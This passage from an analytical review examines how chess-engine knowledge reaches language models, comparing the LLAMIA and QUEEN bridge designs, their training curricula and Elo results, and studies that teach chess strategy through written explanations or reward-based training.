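Soft tokens take up much less space than text tables when a system has to cover many positions. A game of 40 moves by each side has 80 positions. At 500 tokens each, the tables would take 40,000 tokens, which is more than the model's limit, while the soft tokens would take 2,560. A system that used tables to comment on whole games would have to leave out most of each table or print it only for critical positions.

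The paper describes the text inconsistently. In the main account, get_policy returns only the top moves in the engine's distribution. In the list of commands, it returns four numbers "per move" after a search just long enough to visit every legal move once. That output would contain more than the full table, and for 35 moves it would take far more than 150 tokens. The reported length fits a short list much better. If LLAMIA-Verb did get every move, its failures would be stronger evidence against using text.

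Features such as king safety are harder to list completely, but they can be put into words. Kim and colleagues passed the names of such concepts to GPT-4o, and other researchers have taught language models chess strategy through written explanations (discussed later). LLAMIA-Verb's text contained no named concepts. Harini and colleagues therefore showed that one short kind of engine report is worse than vectors, but did not test a longer or better one.

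### Can a puzzle's appeal be put into words?

Their best evidence against any kind of text is puzzle interest, which they say has no equivalent in words. Lichess's basic formula for players' votes subtracts the downvotes from the upvotes and divides by the total, according to a forum post, *Puzzle issues resulting in a huge drop of puzzle quality*. A puzzle with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 0.8. Lichess also weights the votes, for example by whether the player solved the puzzle.

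Harini and colleagues argue that a puzzle's interest depends on how BT4 spreads its probabilities over the moves and how the moves' values differ. Soft tokens supposedly give the language model direct access to both. If these are the signals that matter, the table of 35 moves would contain them too.

One of their own controls also fits poorly with this argument. They trained a small two-layer network to predict puzzle interest directly from the same BT4 activations that the bridge uses. Its rank correlation with the players' votes was −0.07, so its predictions carried no useful signal. For difficulty, the correlation was only 0.15.

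The control may be weak, since it matched only 14% of human moves, no more than the linear probes described earlier. Its failure on puzzle interest is therefore poor evidence that the activations contain no signal, but it also does not support the claim that a signal can be read from them.

Another possible explanation is that predicting a puzzle's appeal to players requires both its solution and BT4's activations. A solution might appeal to players because it is surprising, for example because BT4 at first gives the winning move a probability of only 2%. A model could detect this by comparing the solution with the activations, but not from either alone. This would explain why the language model scored 0.07 with the solution but no engine, the small network scored −0.07 with the activations but no solution, and LLAMIA scored 0.52 with both.

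If so, the missing information might be a single number, the probability of the solution's first move. A list of the engine's top moves would omit it in exactly the surprising cases. Comparing that probability with the votes would test this, and requires only the Lichess data and a copy of BT4.

Other research suggests that a few numbers can capture part of what people enjoy in chess. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) aims to generate puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions, and scores each puzzle by comparing short engine searches with long ones. The most important number is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. A puzzle scores high if its solution looks bad in a short search but wins in a long one.

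Training on this score raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, and experts rated the resulting puzzles more creative and enjoyable than puzzles from a book. Feng and colleagues also wrote programs that detect themes associated with beauty. The search depth and the names of the themes would add perhaps 20 tokens to a prompt.

*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) reports a similar result for single moves. Its classifiers used an engine's estimates of winning chances and the size of the engine's search to predict which moves people call brilliant. Guessing would be 50% accurate, while a weighted sum of such numbers reached 74% and the best neural network reached 79%. Moves were more likely to count as brilliant if Maia, a network that imitates human players, underestimated them.

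Neither study predicted votes on Lichess puzzles, and those votes also reflect less refined preferences. *Deep Analysis of Lichess Puzzles*, which covers 5.5 million puzzles, found that the three least popular themes were all hard ones. But difficulty probably explains only a little, because LLAMIA-Verb predicted difficulty fairly well, at 0.45, and still scored 0.08 for interest.

LLAMIA-Verb could have obtained some of the search numbers itself, because one of its commands starts a Leela search of any length. It could have compared a short search with a long one, but it did not learn to do so. This counts slightly in favour of vectors, which gave LLAMIA a usable signal without needing that comparison. But the prompt did not suggest the comparison, and a 14-billion-parameter model would have had to discover by trial and error that it predicts what people like. A program could run both searches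 beforehand and put the result in the text.

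## Reading a chess network at every layer: QUEEN

LLAMIA's bridge receives 1,024 numbers per position, all from one late layer of Leela. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton presented QUEEN, whose language model can look up Leela's activations for every square at every layer. Given a position, QUEEN writes a few paragraphs of analysis, then gives a best move, a principal variation, up to four promising moves and an evaluation.

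The source network is BT5, a successor to BT4 that also has 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. The language model is SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. QUEEN takes 16 sets of activations from BT5, presumably the vectors that enter the first layer and the output of each of the 15 layers. Each set covers 64 squares, so QUEEN takes 1,048,576 numbers per position, about a thousand times as many as LLAMIA's bridge receives.

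The bridge consists of 16 cross-attention blocks, placed before every second layer of the language model until all 16 are used. Each block reads one set of BT5's activations, in order from earliest to last. The language model's first layers therefore work with activations that are close to the raw board, and only a few layers remain after BT5's final activations enter to turn them into a word.

Bhaskar and colleagues adapted this design from an image system called Flamingo so that the language model would accumulate board features at several scales. The probing results described earlier support the idea, since some concepts were easiest to detect in early layers and others in late ones. But every bridge the team tried uses all 16 sets, so their results don't show how much a bridge to the last layer alone would lose.

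### Why the gate starts at zero

A new cross-attention block has random weights, so at first it outputs noise. SmolLM3 can't adapt to this noise because it stays frozen while the bridge learns to read the board. Sixteen such blocks could leave SmolLM3 unable to write a sentence before the bridge had learned anything.

Each block therefore multiplies its output by tanh(α) before adding it to the language model's vector. The number α is learned, and tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large inputs. Suppose the first two numbers in the language model's vector are 2.0 and −1.0, and the first two in the untrained block's output are 5.0 and 3.0.

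| α | tanh(α) | Vector after the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0, −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.5, −0.7 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 5.8, 1.3 |

Training starts with α at 0, which keeps the gate closed, so the vector passes through unchanged. While the gate is closed, the block's other weights don't affect the answer, so the first correction can change only α. Once the gate has opened slightly, training can improve the other weights too, and the gate opens further if the chess information helps.

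### A curriculum of board questions

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the bridge on four stages of questions that a chess program can answer exactly. The table shows their question types applied to the earlier position where Black's knight on b4 can fork White's king and rook from c2, while White threatens mate on f7.

| Stage | Example question | Answer | Accuracy by question type |
|---|---|---|---|
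| Pieces now | What piece is on b4? | Black's knight | 99.97% |
| Interactions now | Which pieces attack and defend f7? | White's queen and bishop attack it, and Black's king defends it | 98.97% |
| Pieces after given moves | The knight goes to c2, White's king to d1, and the knight takes on a1. What piece is on a1? | Black's knight | 99.97% |
| Interactions after given moves | The knight goes to c2. Which pieces attack a1? | Black's knight | 96.07% |

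The other interaction questions cover a piece's legal moves, all possible captures or checks, the ways out of a check, and whether a position is checkmate. Each stage mixes in some questions from the earlier ones so that the bridge can still answer them. Across all stages, training can run for up to 240,000 steps of 256 questions each, or about 61 million questions.

Attackers, captures and checks are the simplest parts of a threat. After the knight moves to c2, the model should answer "Black's knight" when asked what attacks e1 and when asked what attacks a1, and those two answers together describe the fork. But no question type covers whether a move is a fork or a pin, or whether a capture wins material.

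QUEEN's text prompt contains an instruction to analyze the given position but no description of the board. The language model can get the pieces' locations only through the bridge, so the accuracies directly measure what information the bridge transmits.

These results mainly show that the language model receives the board position, because the rules of chess determine every answer. The model could read the pieces from BT5's earliest activations and work out the attackers itself, without using BT5's judgement about good moves.

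At 96.07% accuracy, an explanation that depended on 20 such answers would contain at least one error more than half the time, assuming the errors were independent.

### New tokens for pieces and squares

Bhaskar and colleagues added 76 tokens to SmolLM3's vocabulary, one for each of the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. SmolLM3's tokenizer splits the names of squares inconsistently, and the model's embeddings for piece names come from ordinary text, where "bishop" usually means a clergyman and "knight" a soldier in armour.

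The new piece tokens describe pieces from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, such as "my knight" or "the opponent's king", and the squares are numbered from that player's side. The curriculum trains only the embeddings of these tokens and the weights of the bridge.

### Three bridges compared

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried soft tokens, as LLAMIA does, but kept the squares separate. For each square, they joined the 16 sets of activations into a list of 16,384 numbers, which a two-layer network turned into one soft token. The language model received the 64 soft tokens in front of the text, with learned vectors marking each square's row and column. This bridge follows LLaVA, another image system.

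Their remaining design computes 64 extra keys and values for the attention in every layer of the language model, instead of adding to the model's input. Each layer can then attend to the board as though it were earlier text. This design was the largest of the three, with about 612 million weights, but it trailed the others by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points in early tests on piece questions, so Bhaskar and colleagues dropped it.

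The table compares the other two bridges when connected to SmolLM3.

| | Cross-attention | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the bridge | 470 million | 83 million |
| Language model during training | Frozen | Partly trained |
| Pieces now | 99.97% | 99.80% |
| Interactions now | 98.97% | 99.00% |
| Pieces after given moves | 99.97% | 99.80% |
| Interactions after given moves | 96.07% | 93.20% |

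Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that cross-attention clearly outperforms soft tokens, but with SmolLM3 the difference is sizeable only on the hardest questions. On those questions, soft tokens scored only 57.2% with Qwen3-4B and 50.7% with Google's Gemma3-4B, compared with 96.8% and 79.8% for cross-attention. However, the researchers stopped those soft-token runs early, after as many steps as the cross-attention runs had taken. The low scores therefore suggest that soft tokens learn more slowly, but don't show how accurate they would eventually become.

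Soft tokens can evidently carry a whole chess position almost without error, at least when there is one token per square. This supports the earlier suspicion that any loss of information about the position in LLAMIA happens before its bridge.

Cross-attention's main advantage is that it worked with a frozen language model. The soft-token version gave poor results until Bhaskar and colleagues also trained small additions to the language model's attention weights. A frozen model can't learn new chess, so improvements during the curriculum must come from the bridge and the new embeddings.

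### Learning from merged analyses

After the curriculum, the model could answer questions about a position but had never seen a full explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues paid $652 for GPT-5.6-Sol to write explanations of 15,000 positions. They discarded explanations that recommended an illegal move or a mistake, defined as a move that, according to Stockfish, lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. Training on the remaining 8,602 produced the first version that could explain its moves. From this stage on, training also changed the language model, though in steps a tenth the size of those used for the bridge.

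This version often recommended bad moves. Bhaskar and colleagues improved it by having it analyze the positions one move ahead, merging the results, and training it on the merged text.

Take the fork position again, with Black to move, and suppose Black's queen can go to e7 to defend f7. The current version of the model recommends the fork, expecting the knight to take the rook, and overlooks the mate. It also lists two other promising moves. A program plays each of the three moves, and the model analyzes the resulting positions from White's side (the evaluations, in pawns, are invented):

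```
Black's move      The model's analysis of the next position        White's score

knight to c2      King to d1. Black must stop the mate,                +3.0
                  and the king then takes the knight.

queen to e7       Bishop to b3, which guards c2 against the fork.      +0.2

pawn to a6        Queen takes f7, checkmate.                           mate
```

A program picks the queen move because it leaves White worst off, so the position is worth −0.2 to Black. Mathematicians call this a Bellman update, which sets a position's value to that of the best position the player can reach from it.

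Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. It might write that the queen should go to e7 to prevent mate, and that the fork fails because Black has no time to take the rook. Its instructions forbid it from adding chess ideas of its own.

Finally, a program compares the new principal variation with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. Here, Stockfish rates the queen move higher than the fork, so the merged explanation becomes a training example. If the new line had been no better than the old one, the program would have discarded it.

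After training, the model can produce the better explanation from the original position alone. In the next round, it can use this result when it analyzes a position one move earlier. Repeating this gradually builds the benefits of search into the model's weights, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict what its search will find.

Each round starts with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles, and games against Stockfish, and usually yields about 250,000 training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues ran seven rounds and named the final version QUEEN.

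QUEEN plays without search, but its training depends on a second engine, Stockfish, which does search. Stockfish picks the final examples and is also used to correct the model's analysis. If all three of the model's moves are bad, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them. If one of the follow-up analyses contains a mistake, the program abandons the original position and starts again from the position the model got wrong. The program also cuts each line off before its first mistake and replaces the model's numerical evaluation in the merged explanation with Stockfish's.

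### Playing strength

QUEEN played 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. The language models it was compared with played the same opponents, with high reasoning effort where available. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives the rating for BT5 alone from Bhaskar and colleagues' results.

| Player | Elo on the Lichess scale |
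|---|---|
| BT5 alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |
| C1-4B | 514 |

C1-4B, from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is about the same size as QUEEN but has no chess network inside. It lost all 32 games. No finite rating fits a player who never scores, so its rating of 514 is best read as a floor.

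QUEEN's rating is rough because it is based on only 32 games. Judging by the opponents' ratings, chance could shift it by about 150 points in either direction. The lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is much too large to be luck, but QUEEN could be somewhat weaker or stronger than the median grandmaster. Bhaskar and colleagues ran so few games because a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often costs more than $15.

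Bhaskar and colleagues also used the known strength of other Leela networks to anchor the ratings to the Lichess scale. Novaknown objects that this calibrates QUEEN's rating with engines from the same family as the one inside QUEEN. An error in the anchoring would shift all the measured ratings together, so it could affect the comparison with grandmasters but would barely affect the comparison with other language models.

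That second comparison has a different weakness, which Novaknown also points out. QUEEN contains a chess engine's network, unlike the large models. The comparison is also somewhat dated. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a leaderboard, published in November, that combines results from ten games, including chess. Gemini 4 Carbon is first, almost 200 points above Gemini-3.1-Pro. The combined score doesn't measure chess strength separately, but QUEEN's lead over the newest models may well be smaller.

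The rating was 1782 after the initial explanations, then 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697 after the seven successive rounds. The dip in the fifth round is small enough to be chance.

QUEEN still plays 290 points below BT5, which gives it an expected score of about 16% against BT5. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap a form of verbalization debt, a term from Harini and colleagues. But the gap was 1,205 points before the seven rounds, and BT5 did not change. Most of the original gap therefore came from insufficient training, and more training might close some of what is left.

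### Good first moves, weaker continuations

A recommended move explains little without the moves that follow it, so Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to check both the first move and the whole principal variation for mistakes. They tested the models on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions.

| | First move sound, puzzles | Whole line sound, puzzles | First move sound, ordinary positions | Whole line sound, ordinary positions |
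|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| C1-4B | 43.2% | – | 38.8% | – |

QUEEN leads Gemini by 9 percentage points on the first move of a puzzle, but by only 2 on the whole line. When QUEEN starts with a sound move, it completes the line without a mistake 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

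A likely reason is that BT5 processes only the starting position. Its activations help most with the first move. For later moves, the language model must itself track the changing board, the task with the lowest accuracy in the curriculum. LLAMIA can avoid this problem by querying its engine again after each hypothetical move.

The comparison isn't exact, because QUEEN's lines may be longer, which would give it more chances to go wrong, and because QUEEN finds the first move in some hard puzzles where Gemini misses it. Jenner and colleagues' experiments suggest that a Leela network computes some future moves from the starting position, so BT5's activations probably help beyond the first move, at least in puzzles.

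### What happens without the chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues tested what BT5 and the curriculum contribute by removing each in turn. To save computing time, they did this right after training on GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, before any of the seven rounds.

| Version | Elo | Sound first moves in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Full system at that stage | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Board as text instead of BT5 | 514 (lost every game) | 9.7% |
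| BT5 without the curriculum | 514 (lost every game) | 1.3% |

The 8,602 written explanations were far too few to teach the language model to read BT5's activations. The model did badly with access to BT5 and almost as badly without it, so access to a strong network is evidently useless to a language model that hasn't learned to read its activations.

Novaknown calculates that removing the engine lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points. That figure subtracts the floor of 514 from the rating of the fully trained system, but the version without BT5 never went through the seven rounds. The matching comparison is with 1782, which gives a drop of 1,268 points. Even that is only a lower limit, because the version without BT5 lost every game.

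The text in this test listed the pieces and their squares. It contained none of BT5's move probabilities or evaluations, unlike the text that LLAMIA-Verb received. The test therefore doesn't show whether vectors convey BT5's knowledge better than words do. Testing that would have required a version that received the board and a report of BT5's preferred moves.

It also leaves open what the activations contribute. They might supply BT5's evaluation of moves, or they might mainly give the language model a clearer representation of the board than a list of pieces does. A small model that misreads the board will lose however good its strategy is. Connecting the same bridge to an untrained chess network with random weights would help separate the two, because such a network still passes on the position of every piece but nothing learned about chess.

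The version without BT5 may also have had less chance to learn. In the full system, the curriculum trains the bridge and the new embeddings, but this version has no bridge. Unless Bhaskar and colleagues trained other weights instead, training on 61 million questions could change very little of the model.

### Is QUEEN copying BT5's move?

BT5's policy head already turns its last activations into a choice of move. The bridge could learn to do the same, and the language model could then invent reasons for that move. Such an explanation might sound convincing but have no connection to why the move is good.

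Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, all with expected win rates within 3% of the best move's. QUEEN chose BT5's top move in 46.2% of them. It disagreed with BT5 in the other 53.8%, choosing another of BT5's top five moves in 39.1% of positions and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN uses BT5's activations to make its own choice.

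The result rules out an exact copy of BT5, but QUEEN could still be an approximate one. Suppose BT5 gives five moves probabilities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. A bridge that reproduces these numbers with an error of 0.02 will often rank a different move first. An imperfect copy would therefore disagree with BT5 most in positions with several good moves. QUEEN also chose BT5's top move more than twice as often as a random pick among five good moves would (about 20%).

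Positions where BT5 is wrong would make a better test. If QUEEN made BT5's errors much more often than other strong players do, that would suggest it was copying BT5. If it often found the right move instead, the language model would have to be contributing something of its own, possibly learned from Stockfish's corrections.

Even if QUEEN chose a move independently, its explanation for the move could be made up afterwards. Agreement rates cannot show whether this happened, because they compare only moves.

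### Strong moves, wrong concepts

QUEEN recommends better moves than GPT-5.6-Sol but describes them less accurately. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5.

| | Moves and variations | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
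| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The grade for concepts measures whether an explanation uses terms such as "fork", "pin" and "outpost" correctly. The judge's instructions give an example of an error, which is calling a move a fork when it doesn't attack two pieces. A 3 means the explanation is generally right but contains serious errors of this kind, and a 2 means it consists mostly of such errors. QUEEN's average is between 2 and 3.

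GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own explanations along with the others and gave itself the highest mark for concepts, 3.61, which may be too high. But bias towards its own work would not explain why it also scored Gemini, another company's model, 0.54 points above QUEEN. Even GPT-5.6-Luna scored slightly higher than QUEEN, despite a chess rating 875 points lower. Bhaskar and colleagues did not ask any chess players to grade the explanations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

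One of QUEEN's published explanations recommends a sensible move, White's queen to c2, and correctly observes that Black's bishop on c8 is undeveloped. But it also describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", when Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It then treats the bishop pair as an advantage for Black, although it also says that White has two bishops.

In the first of these errors, QUEEN's output has the right piece on the right square, so the bridge did pass the information about the board to the language model. The mistake is in what the language model wrote about that information. The same model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked which piece stands on f8.

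Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the problem to repeatedly training the model on merged explanations. If the model invents a fork while analyzing one of the three follow-up positions, that fork can remain in the merged explanation and become part of the next round's training data. They add that this process can't teach the model to describe patterns it has never seen described.

The filters in the training process make this explanation plausible. Stockfish checks the moves at several points, but nothing checks the reasons given for them. Suppose an analysis recommends a good knight move and calls it a fork, although the knight attacks only the king. The move passes Stockfish's check, and Qwen3.8-27B has instructions not to correct the analysis. The model then trains on a good move with a false reason. Over seven rounds, the selection favours better moves but does not favour naming concepts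 correctly.

Bhaskar and colleagues grade concepts only in the finished QUEEN, so we can't tell whether errors built up over the seven rounds. If the grade was already about 2.8 before those rounds, the errors didn't build up, and something else must be the cause.

The language model's small size may be part of the reason, since C1-4B is similarly small and scored even lower. The new tokens may also contribute, because SmolLM3 learned what a fork is from sentences containing the ordinary word "knight", and the new token for a knight may connect less well to that knowledge.

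Another version of QUEEN learned its first explanations from the template program described earlier instead of from GPT-5.6-Sol. For each position, the program builds a small tree of variations. It includes mistakes that a weak human player might make, generated by a network trained to imitate such players, so that the explanations show why a tempting move fails. The program computes the features it mentions, so it calls a pawn undefended only when nothing defends it.

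This version reached 2115 after the initial training, 333 points above the version that learned from GPT-5.6-Sol. After three more rounds it was still ahead, 2497 to 2346. Bhaskar and colleagues published only its playing strength, which doesn't show whether starting from computed facts also reduced false forks. The later rounds would still have let new errors through.

A filter for at least the simplest concepts would be easy to add. A program could search each merged explanation for the word "fork", find the move it refers to, and count the valuable pieces that the moved piece attacks. If it found fewer than two, it would discard the explanation, as the existing filter discards a bad move. Pins and undefended pieces would need similar rules. A claim that White has the initiative or a lasting advantage in space would be much harder to check.

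## Teaching chess strategy through words or rewards alone

A player needs to know what to do in the positions that are likely to arise, and explaining that may take only a few sentences, not a description of all of BT5's million activations. Sentences are also easy to check and need no bridge between the engine and the language model. A system that teaches people also has to use words at some point.

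Cui, Ling and Ng's *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) provides the best experimental support for this view. They turned an engine's play into written descriptions and measured whether people and language models played better after reading them.

### From an engine's moves to a paragraph

Cui and colleagues define a complete strategy as a rule that gives a move for every position in which it is the player's turn. A partial strategy covers only some of those positions. In the earlier position with the black knight on b4, a partial strategy for Black might be to move the queen to e7 now to stop the mate, and then, if White replies with an irrelevant pawn move, to move the knight to c2, forking the king and rook.

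Stockfish has a complete strategy in this sense, because it can find a move in any position, but nobody could write it all down. Cui and colleagues therefore used puzzles of a fixed length and built a small tree of moves for each. The tree includes only Stockfish's best move on each of the player's turns, and the three replies Stockfish ranks highest on each of the opponent's turns. If the player has two moves, the tree contains seven moves (a first move, three replies and an answer to each). If the player has four, it contains 79.

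A program gave a language model the tree as structured text, along with the position, and prompted it for a short description that another player could follow. The model was either o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, or gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model. In some versions, the model then criticized and rewrote its description up to three times.

In one puzzle, Black's king should capture a white rook on d6. o3's description gives this move and Black's answers to three replies by White, and says that Black ends up a rook ahead. Like most of the published examples, it is largely a list of moves written as sentences.

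### Playing from the description

A description can sound convincing and still omit the move a player needs, so Cui and colleagues scored descriptions by the play that followed. The player reads the description and makes a first move. A program tries three strong replies and gets the player's answer to each. Play continues from the answer that turned out worst for the player, and the process repeats until the puzzle ends. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and a formula converts the evaluation into a winning chance:

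```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-0.00368 x centipawns))
```

An even position scores 0.5, and a lead of three pawns scores about 0.75. The table gives averages over 100 Lichess puzzles, with both language models as players. o3 wrote all the descriptions.

| What the player receives besides the position | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Names of the puzzle's themes | 0.61 | 0.32 |
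| Description based on the themes | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| The same description, rewritten | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| The tree itself | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Stockfish plays instead | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With the rewritten description, o3 closed 90% of the gap between its unaided score and Stockfish's. Cui and colleagues call verbalization useful but lossy, because most descriptions did worse than the tree. The rewritten description, however, matched the tree for o3 and slightly beat it for gpt-oss-120b.

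Rewriting the descriptions helped only when the writer knew enough chess. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote its own descriptions, o3's score fell from 0.80 to 0.68. For the puzzle with the rook on d6, gpt-oss-120b correctly wrote in its first description that Black had the advantage, but concluded in its rewrite that Black was already lost.

A player could score well on this test without learning what a fork is. The test program and the program that builds the tree both choose the opponent's replies by Stockfish's ranking, so a player who follows a complete description for one position never faces a reply that it doesn't cover. Giving the player a new position that contains the same idea would test whether the description had taught any strategy.

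### Labels without moves

The themes in the table are labels that Lichess attaches to its puzzles, such as "fork". They are more reliable than labels from a probe because players vote to correct them. They still made no difference to o3's play, and they helped gpt-oss-120b much less than the moves did.

When o3 expanded the labels into a description, gpt-oss-120b improved further. Cui and colleagues found that o3 had expanded them partly by adding moves from its own analysis. Such moves are unreliable. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, for example, both writers recommended captures by Black's queen, but the only legal capture was the king taking the rook.

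Adding the labels to the tree didn't help either. o3 scored 0.79 with a description based on both and 0.81 with one based on the tree alone. Cui and colleagues had hoped that concepts would make the descriptions shorter, but the models often added the concepts' names to the end of the list of moves.

These results are evidence against using labels as instructions for play. They are less relevant to commentary, where Kim and colleagues' system already had the move and only had to explain it.

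### Other replies and human readers

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students, most of them rated between beginner and strong club level. Each student solved 30 puzzles from the 2003 book *Chess Tactics for Kids*: ten without help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a description by o3. o3 then played the same puzzles. Perfect play would score 0.72.

| Description | Students, best reply only | Students, three replies | o3, best reply only | o3, three replies |
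|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| From the book | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| By o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Testing only the main line, in which the opponent always plays the best reply, would have made o3's descriptions look better than they are. On that line, o3 played perfectly with its own description, and the students also did best with it. When the program tried three replies, scores fell by about 0.1 with o3's descriptions but by only 0.04 to 0.06 with the book's solutions.

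This is surprising, because o3's descriptions cover the other replies and the book often doesn't. In one puzzle, White's queen captures on d5. The book explains in a single sentence that if Black's queen takes back, a knight fork on c7 regains the queen. o3's version covers three replies, but wrongly calls the captured knight a pawn. Perhaps the students who understood the idea could work out the other replies themselves, but the experiment did not test this.

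With three replies, the students did slightly better with the book, and o3 did slightly better with its own descriptions. Cui and colleagues suggest that people and language models may benefit from different kinds of description. The evidence for this is weak, because the students' scores differ by only 0.02, which could easily be chance with 30 students.

o3 and the students differed more clearly in how much they gained. o3's descriptions closed 69% of the gap between o3's unaided score and perfect play, but only 27% of the students' gap. The students could see the text throughout the puzzle, so forgetting it can't explain their smaller gain. Some may have struggled with the notation or trusted their own ideas more. An experiment with only language models as players would have greatly overestimated how much these descriptions help people.

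### The cost of wording and the cost of a weak reader

A player with the tree has Stockfish's exact moves, so any shortfall from Stockfish's score is due to the player. Any further drop when a description replaces the tree is due to the wording. Cui and colleagues also ran the test on 50 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which has much less written about it in English. On these positions, o3 scored 0.08 unaided, 0.39 with a description and 0.45 with the tree, and the engine scored 0.65.

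| Player | Lost even with the exact moves | Lost when a description replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| o3, chess | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b, chess | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| o3, xiangqi | 0.20 | 0.06 |

These figures use o3's descriptions before rewriting. The losses from wording are about as large as the variation between runs. For gpt-oss-120b in chess and o3 in xiangqi, the player's own weakness causes losses several times as large. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 uses the xiangqi tree as a hint and still relies on its judgement, since following the tree should take little skill.

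Language therefore works very well for choosing moves in a known position. But the tree is also text, so the comparison doesn't measure what is lost between an engine's activations and its list of moves. The LLAMIA-Verb comparison addresses that loss.

### Forty thousand explanations

A description of one position can't help with the next. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang and colleagues instead trained a small language model on explanations so that it might learn to solve puzzles it had never seen.

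Stockfish first found the principal variation for each puzzle. Gemini-3-Flash received it along with the puzzle's themes and difficulty, then wrote four to ten sentences of reasoning that ended in the correct move. Tang and colleagues told it to write as though it didn't know the answer, because they worried that explanations written backwards from the solution would teach the student model to justify moves rather than find them.

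They trained Qwen3-4B on about 39,600 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on a similar number of new puzzles, with a reward of 1 for Stockfish's move and 0 for any other. The resulting model is C1-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct first moves on 900 test puzzles, 400 sorted by difficulty and 500 by theme.

| | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | By theme | All |
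|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 51 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 46 | 41 |
| C1-4B | 65 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 54 | 48 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 65 | 59 | 34 | 19 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 84 | 54 | 31 | 85 | 77 |

Qwen3-4B started close to zero, so this is a large improvement. C1-4B also needs only 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,418 for Gemini-3-Flash.

C1-4B beats its teacher, Gemini-3-Flash, overall, a result Tang and colleagues emphasize. The lead comes entirely from the puzzles sorted by theme, and they had balanced the training data by theme. On the 400 puzzles sorted by difficulty, C1-4B averages 41% and Gemini-3-Flash 44%, which contradicts their description of the lead as consistent across difficulty levels. The teacher also had Stockfish's answers when it wrote the explanations, but not when it took the test.

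Reinforcement learning helped at every level except expert, where the score fell by four points. On 100 puzzles, a drop that small could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues think the explanations of hard puzzles may not capture why the moves work. As in QUEEN's training, Stockfish checks only the moves, not the reasons given for them.

Before reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 20% with 8,000 explanations to 30% with 16,000 and 41% with the full set. Wording also mattered, as accuracy with 8,000 explanations was 16% without the instruction to feign ignorance. However, Tang and colleagues report no version trained on the same moves without explanations, so some of the improvement may come simply from seeing 39,600 correct answers.

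C1-4B scored 43.2% on puzzles in the later test by Bhaskar and colleagues, slightly below the 48% reported by Tang and colleagues, even though the later test accepted any reasonable move, not only the best one. On ordinary positions it found a reasonable move 38.8% of the time. This helps explain why it lost all 32 games, since at that rate the chance of five reasonable moves in a row is below 1%.

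The lost games are weak evidence against teaching through words, because C1-4B trained only on puzzles, which have one move that is much better than the rest. Most positions in a game have no such move. Even C1-4B's weakest opponent was rated 1978. The steady gains from more explanations suggest that Tang and colleagues had not reached the limit of the method, at least for puzzles.

### A score for every move

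Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used a chess network only to grade moves. The 270-million-parameter network estimates the chance of winning after any move. The language models, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, received a position and a list of its legal moves, wrote out some reasoning and chose a move. A move with an estimated 67% chance of winning earned a reward of 0.67.

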